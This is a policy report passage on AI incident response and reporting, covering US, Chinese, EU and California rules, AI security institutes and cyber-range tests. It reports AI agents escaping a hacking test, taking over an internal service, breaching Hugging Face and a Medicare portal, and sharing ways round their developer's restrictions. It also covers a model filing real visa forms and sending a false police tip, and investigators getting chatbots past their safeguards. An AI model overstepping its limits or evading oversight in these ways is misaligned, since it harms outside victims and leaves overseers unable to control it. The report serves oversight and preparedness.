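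The scale gives agencies a common way to rate incidents, but it works less well for an AI agent that has done little damage so far. An official rating the Hugging Face breach on the day it became public could reasonably have chosen level 1 or 2, at which the plan requires little or nothing, even though the agents were still running inside OpenAI. A scale for AI incidents should also include whether the system is still active and whether anyone can stop it.

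Officials may also struggle to decide which events to count together. The draft lets them rate a group of related incidents as one. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and disruption at banks came close together. According to Matthews, US officials had no evidence that the disruptions were coordinated or malicious. Someone using the scale during such a week would have to decide whether to rate the events as several moderate incidents or one severe one before knowing the cause.

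The draft covers only the cyber side of an incident and leaves consequences such as cancelled operations to other emergency plans. Its definition of a cyber incident, like Australia's cyber category, excludes a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. The definition also poorly fits a developer that has lost control of its own agents. Responders most need to reach that developer, but it is not the victim and may not be an attacker in the sense investigators usually mean. Participation is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government.

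CISA describes the updated national plan as a flexible framework, not a step-by-step manual. That is reasonable for a national plan, but someone still has to write the manuals. The public had until 14 February 2025 to comment (CISA, 2024), and Newsweek still described the update as a draft in November 2026.

### Washington's documents on AI

In January 2025 CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains what information AI developers and users can share with the agency about vulnerabilities and attacks, and how the agency will use it. The playbook is useful to a company that has already decided to report something, but sharing is voluntary. It treats AI mainly as a target for attackers and has no procedure for shutting down a dangerous AI agent.

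President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI to be included in the standards, methods and portable equipment that incident-response teams use. It also told CISA to revise its general response playbooks so that agencies' heads of information security would consult their chief AI officers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. A new centre would share information about threats to AI security with operators of critical infrastructure.

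There is little public evidence that these measures have produced a working response plan. Four months later, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" that still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money. The Future Society, which works with federal officials on emergency preparedness, continues to call for playbooks based on the Action Plan's mandate.

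In November 2026, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Such guidance matters because warnings can fail to reach the people in charge, as they did at OpenAI before the July breach.

### China's emergency plan and the measures that followed

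China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 mentions AI briefly. It calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The entry does not specify who would stop such an incident. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should establish systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

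In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued more detailed emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including AI-generated cyber-attacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, act quickly and then assess their own performance. In October China also amended its Cybersecurity Law to mention the monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

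China thus has an official playbook written for AI incidents, which the United States lacks. It covers less than the national plan might suggest. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. TC260's separate safety framework discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is not binding.

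Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, already works this way, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Such thresholds can delay the release of a dangerous model. They are less useful once an agent has already escaped control, because officials then need a trigger based on what the agent is doing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal emphasizes prevention, comparing it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

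### From early proposals to federal readiness

Wasil and colleagues had to rely on hypothetical scenarios when they made the case for AI emergency preparedness in 2024. They wrote one for each of three threats (loss of control, theft of a model and AI-assisted biological weapons) and looked for gaps in how the US government would detect and respond to it. In one scenario, employees worry that their company's model may be dangerous but don't know whom in government to tell. They recommend regular interviews with staff at AI companies and a hotline answered by people who can recognise an AI emergency. They also note that the National Preparedness Report, the federal review of readiness for emergencies, omitted AI risks.

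Since then, California has introduced legal protection for some employees who report AI dangers, and an AI agent has actually escaped during a hacking test. The escape looked different from the 2024 scenario, in which AI greatly accelerates AI research until nobody can control the process. Planners who had prepared only for that scenario might have missed the escape, but an instruction to investigate any agent that got out of its test environment would have covered both.

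Somani and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND report on loss of control, say it is hard to set a trigger because experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Detection relies heavily on developers' own tests, which few outsiders check, and a model may behave differently once people are using it. They therefore recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and improve the tests. They also recommend that governments track large computing resources and consider compulsory incident reporting, and that developers establish and practise procedures for passing warnings upwards.

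For containment, Somani and colleagues recommend fast, flexible measures and more research, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. This matters for planning because a playbook like the hospital example depends on somebody still being able to switch the system off. Responders often won't know which kind of incident they face, so they would need to start containment while others prepared for it to fail.

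CNAS covers a wider range of risks and says more about how government should work. It groups its recommendations under awareness of new risks, the ability to change policy quickly and incident response. An adequately funded CAISI would become the government's centre of technical expertise and coordinate work on AI risks across agencies. A working group on AI and national security would prepare policy options for particular scenarios and report regularly to Congress.

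To improve incident response, CNAS wants AI companies to help revise CISA's playbooks and join the planned information-sharing centre. It also recommends joint exercises, a permanent process for learning from each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding to incidents in real time. Its argument is partly commercial. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades, and CNAS thinks a practised response could prevent a similar panic over AI.

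The two reports differ on how hard to press companies. RAND's report recommends that governments consider compulsory reporting now. CNAS prefers to strengthen voluntary arrangements while officials draft compulsory ones in case the voluntary ones fail. It expects failure to become more likely as companies have more to lose from openness. In 2026, OpenAI was slow to disclose what its agents had done, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory sooner.

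Both reports' recommendations would help a government get the information, contacts and expertise to write a playbook, but neither report contains a finished one. Officials would still have to choose the thresholds and name the people who act on them.

### Local responders and the GAO test

National plans also depend on the police, fire and ambulance services that arrive first. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested in spring 2026 whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. Investigators tested each chatbot once, with two tests involving attacks meant to cause mass casualties and two involving attacks meant to cause economic damage, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

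In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that all four chatbots it tested produced attack plans, which it judged feasible after doing its own research and interviewing experts. Each chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got round the safeguards. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it into a plan in under 12 hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months.

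GAO's tests are good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weaker evidence about how much more likely attacks have become. Four tests are too few to compare the products, and GAO acknowledged that the time needed would vary with the user's experience. Its investigators did not carry out any of the plans, so the tests did not measure how often a beginner could do so. FedScoop reports that all four companies told GAO their products had improved since the tests.

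Existing mass-casualty plans would mostly apply to such an attack, because its injuries and damage would be familiar to local services. The main change may be less warning, since police have less time to receive a tip or notice suspicious behaviour if a plotter no longer needs weeks of research. Local plans could therefore include a contact at each major AI company who can preserve a suspect's conversations, which might reveal accomplices or further targets. *AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders* (Carey, 2026) reports that Hassan plans a Senate hearing in January.

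### Whether such plans are only paper exercises

The sociologist Lee Clarke called some contingency plans "fantasy documents" because they reassure the public about disasters that nobody knows how to control. One of his examples was the plan for oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound, which called for equipment to reach a spill within five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, the response barge was out of service for repairs, and crews took more than twice as long to arrive.

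An AI plan could easily be worse than an oil company's spill plan. Oil companies had at least dealt with spills before, but nobody has experience of recovering from a large loss-of-control incident, and new models may make a scenario obsolete within months. A plan can also do harm if it persuades ministers that the problem is under control, as Britain's influenza strategy did before COVID-19.

Planners can prepare for an event without predicting it exactly. In July 1989 a United Airlines jet lost all its hydraulic controls, a failure for which the crew had no procedure, and crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Local emergency services had planned for the crash of a large airliner, even though aircraft of that size did not normally use the airport. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, largely because of the pilots' skill and because rescuers and hospital staff already knew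 their jobs.

Chatham House recommends modular tools that organisations can adapt to different crises, and suggests that the UN's technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem. If so, officials will be able to reuse much of their preparation and correct it after smaller incidents.

The objection applies most to detailed predictions of how an AI system will behave, and much less to agreements on who will answer the phone, save the evidence and suspend an account. Officials can check those agreements before a disaster. To test the hospital playbook, they could call every number on the contact list late on a Saturday night and ask each cloud company how long it would take to suspend an account.

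## How governments are told of an AI incident

Officials can use a contact list only once they know about an incident, and the first person to see an AI incident usually works for a company. In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

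### From the first alert to a duty officer

A government can learn of an incident late because the company itself was slow to notice it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police complained of a two-month delay, but most of that time passed before the company noticed the tip. Reporting deadlines generally run from discovery, so they do little to improve poor monitoring and may even favour companies that monitor poorly.

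Someone on call then has to recognise that an alert matters to people outside the company. OpenAI's responders failed to recognise this on 27 June and let the hacking test continue. Staff who see no reason to stop a test are unlikely to call a government about it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers of advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", to agree on indicators and severity scores in advance.

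Legal review comes next, and lawyers have reason to wait until the facts are settled. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find all of that useful. In the Australian case, OpenAI finished its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings, and it has apologised for doing so. Rules for cyber-attacks offer a partial remedy. Under a rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a company would have 72 hours to report once it had a "reasonable belief" that an incident had happened, and would send supplementary reports later (Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA outlines triggers for reporting cyber incidents in proposed rulemaking* (2024)).

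The company must also decide whom to tell, and sometimes it is unclear which company should report. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, so the laboratory and Google could each have left the report to the other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work.

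Finally, a duty officer has to decide how urgent the report is. According to the text published by CounselStack, California's law requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The officer would also need to know whether the AI agent is still running, which company hosts it, which outside systems it has reached, and whom to phone.

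### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and its voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it.

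| Rule | Reportable incident | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an "appropriate" authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
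| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | EU AI Office | None of its own | No duty to report |

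California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk materialises. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, which KPMG's *State AI safety laws* (2026) lists as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyber-attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading human control.

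The fourth kind requires no injury, but the model must have used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. This must have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), this clause determines whether a developer must report an event before it does harm. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its bill tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

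California's attorney general enforces SB 53's penalty for failing to report an incident only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

The EU has a separate reporting schedule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or recruitment. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, requires some providers to send these reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

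### Whether OpenAI had to report the July breach

The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so under California's law only the deception clause could apply. It arguably did, because the agents used their message board to share ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. But an OpenAI team had noticed the message board in May, which makes it harder to call the board deceptive. The company could also have argued that agents hunting for test answers did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, though that would be harder to argue now that it has described the incident as a "warning shot". Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's definition.

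It is also unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. The breach caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act, except possibly serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI, which has signed the code of practice, did report the breach to the AI Office. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

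Even if the laws had covered these events, the deadline for a first report would have depended heavily on which event started the reporting period. The table shows that deadline, assuming that the event qualified and that New York's law and California's proposed 48-hour limit had already been in force.

| Event that starts the clock | California proposal (48 hours) | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California now (15 days) |
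|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: an alert reaches on-call staff | 29 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the reporting periods began on 20 July, all these deadlines fell after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, so officials could have learned of the company's role from the news. California's 15-day period would have ended on the day state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI with questions based on press reports.

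Under the EU code, a report on the 5 July takeover would have been due the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have named Hugging Face in it, but could have told the AI Office that agents had taken control of a service at OpenAI and that the company had resumed testing. Under a 48-hour rule, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day the tests restarted, and an official who understood it might have asked OpenAI to wait. Under California's current rule, OpenAI could lawfully have reported nothing until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

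The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. A company could meet a 48-hour limit and still not have to report the takeover, because nobody was hurt.

### Wider definitions in Washington and Sacramento

The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The takeover fits this definition well. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition excludes actions that an attacker has tricked the agent into taking, so a company might have to establish why an agent misbehaved before reporting it. It would be better for the company to report the event first and classify it afterwards.

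Another case shows how much this definition differs from California's. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that could not load a practice version of a US visa form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The model appears to have crossed a control boundary, which would make this a control incident. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the episode hurt nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic.

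The federal practices are voluntary, however, and Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications led the White House's new Super Intelligence Force to take its first action. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a reporting process. A company might well obey because it does so much business with the government, but the order has no statutory definition or penalty, which leaves room for legal dispute.

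California could give federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this route would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard. Companies would also avoid having to write two reports about the same emergency.

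On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert group's recommendations, which go further. They would cut the deadline for most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour limit for "imminent catastrophic risks", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). They would also expand the range of incidents that companies must report and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). July's events suggest that expanding the range of incidents would help more than shortening the deadline, though the deadline has attracted more attention.

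### Incidents that no developer can see

Developers cannot report what happens to an open-weight model after somebody downloads it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026) cite this work in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* to argue that New York's law relies too much on the cost and computing power used to train a model. They propose defining risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collecting reports from all the companies that supply and deploy it.

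Governments can also learn of incidents from victims. California lets members of the public report incidents, but it only requires its emergency office to review reports from developers. The state also asks on its form why the event counts as a critical safety incident. Hugging Face could not have answered that on 16 July, when it did not know whose model had attacked it. A form for victims should cover only what they saw, and officials should compare the reports and question developers.

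### Too many reports, or too few honest ones

Companies worry that broad rules will produce more reports than the authorities can handle. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, told a congressional hearing that CISA was already "deluged with information that's not helpful to them" (GovCIO's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*). When Congress was drafting the cyber-reporting law, the technology industry asked in testimony for at least 72 hours to report, along with confidentiality and protection from liability (Miller 2021). The law Congress passed in 2022 gave companies 72 hours.

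Hogsett has an interest in lighter rules, but she is probably right that companies report defensively when they fear a penalty for leaving something out. One answer is to require reports only for grave events. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would make reports compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. That would limit the number of reports, but it would have let OpenAI decide whether to report the takeover of 5 July. It might be better to require a short report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment or takes over a system without permission, and to keep reports of smaller failures voluntary.

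Aviation shows that an authority can handle a large volume of reports if it has the staff. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses, and it now receives around 100,000 reports a year. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. Regulators have acted on many of the hazards reported. *AI incident reporting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the system with a drastic fall in deaths, which is too strong because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period.

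Parts of aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. There are thousands of pilots, so it is hard to guess who filed a report, but only a few companies train frontier models, and an expert could often identify the company from the description of an incident. AI developers also face lawsuits that could cost them far more than a pilot's fine. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had made deceptive claims about safety and was a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). A $1 million fine for not reporting is small compared with a case like that, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to risk the fine.

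*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they disclose near misses. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the federal task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a federal policy would not by itself stop a state from suing. The aviation rule, which protects prompt reports of near misses but gives no protection for serious harm or concealment, seems a sensible model. Larger fines for failing to report would also help.

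### What the authorities do with reports

California keeps incident reports largely secret. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But SB 53 sets up no channel for warning victims, and the owner of a website that an AI agent has taken over needs to know within hours. The federal practices list contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three separate steps. This is better because a company can keep its technical report confidential and still warn the people it has harmed.

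Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the system works. The governor's announcement mentions "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms, but that is a count of escapes, not of reports to the state. From 2027, California must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. A total alone will be of little use, and it would be more useful to know how long companies took to report, how long officials took to read the reports and how often they acted on them.

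SB 53 requires officials to review developers' reports but sets no deadline for the review and prescribes no response. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences reports will have. The Office of Emergency Services already staffs a warning centre day and night for earthquakes, fires and other disasters, but it has much less experience with AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California still has to make. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined the office. The office will need more people who can understand these reports, including some on the night shift, because a 48-hour deadline helps little if a report that arrives on Friday evening isn't understood until Monday.

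## AI security institutes as early-warning and response bodies

Most of the officials best able to interpret an incident report work in the AI security institutes that test advanced models. An institute can also give a warning before any incident occurs, by finding out what a model can do before its public release.

### How a test becomes a warning

The developer first gives the institute access to an unreleased model, preferably without its safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much it costs. They then judge how much the model would help real attackers, who may be unable to get it or remove its safeguards, and whose targets may be better defended than the simulation. Ministers and infrastructure operators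 need to hear that judgement early enough to repair their systems.

In Britain and the United States, most of this testing depends on the developer's goodwill. The company decides whether to offer a model, which version to offer and how long before the launch. A model that it doesn't plan to release may never reach the testers. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so even an excellent pre-release test would probably have missed it. The EU's AI Office has more leverage. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a general-purpose model.

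### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 with £100 million. No Act of Parliament created it and it is not a regulator, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones. This comparison mattered because some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

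The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency in the Commerce Department. It too began without its own law, and with much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year and later renegotiated them, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The new agreements cover assessment both before and after release, which would be useful in an emergency involving a model already on sale.

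Neither institute appears to have a formal role in directing the response to an emergency. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turns AISI's findings on hacking into advice and helps victims of attacks. AISI has no equally obvious partner for findings about loss of control.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", such as companies that want to fix their software before the public can use the models.

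The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main jobs to security and finance officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA design a classified set of tests and the voluntary framework for access. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The designers must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had left Commerce out of that consultation.

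It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows more than a standards agency about what foreign hackers can do. But classified findings are harder to pass on to a rural hospital or a local water company. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so they would give no warning of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

BGR adds that the draft had allowed 90 days, while some in industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough to run most existing tests but too short to build a difficult new one, which took AISI five months in 2026. It is also too short for most infrastructure operators to replace old equipment.

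*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models the framework covered. It initially exempted open-weight models, although officials told companies in August that they were considering extending it to them (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Mitchell, 2026). That exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

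Observers disagree about how voluntary the framework is. The order rules out compulsory licensing, which Just Security, a law and policy site, argues the president could not have imposed without a statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

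The Fable 5 decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way round the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as "not based on any formal testing process". The US government showed it could act on a warning within days, but the warning came from a company rather than an AI security institute.

### Two cyber ranges, eight months apart

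AISI measures models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, its hardest range.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 machines, weakly defended | Hardened company network with automated protection |
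| Planted route for the attacker | Yes, in 32 steps | No |
| Starting point | Already inside the network | Network access without login details, plus extra access through a router error |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Success | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| Time | About 20 hours for a human expert (AISI's estimate) | Median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra |
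| Cost | About $85 for a full-length run of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported an April result showing that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps in a test range, against 16 for Opus 4.6. But the range had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

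The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models one objective in Zero Energy, which was to recover the stored password data of an administrator in the fictional company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes nobody had deliberately left for them. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate in these conditions were 77 per cent or less, 12 successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

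The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a router fault let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching, so the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection. The range was smaller than most company networks. However, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved them.

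AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means about one in 12 still got through.

### How much time defenders had

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI launched the model at about the time it published its safety report, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) dates to 17 November. It also matters when attackers might get an open-weight model of similar ability, because they could remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight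 Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 1 December: AISI reports on Zero Energy | 238 days |
| 13 November: AISI finishes testing GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November: OpenAI's safety report, at about the launch | 4 days |
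| 17 November | 1 December: AISI's public warning | 14 days |
| 1 December | 17 March to 17 June 2027: open-weight models catch up, if the lag stays the same | 106 to 198 days |

Organisations thus had nearly eight months between the two reports, but the capability arrived sooner, because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released before GPT-6.2 Astra, could also beat the range. OpenAI warned the public before AISI did. In August it said that it could not rule out its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", for Astra, and its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra gave that model the rating. AISI published its warning, which added independent evidence, about two weeks after the newer model's launch.

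The last row of the table is the most useful to defenders but the least certain. AISI cautions that the past lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps of 2026. The NCSC expects comparable open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Attackers don't have to wait for the best models. On 22 September, Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in repairs. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). By that measure, defenders had about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the rise in attacks. The attackers used hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold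 access to closed ones, and they exploited only familiar weaknesses.

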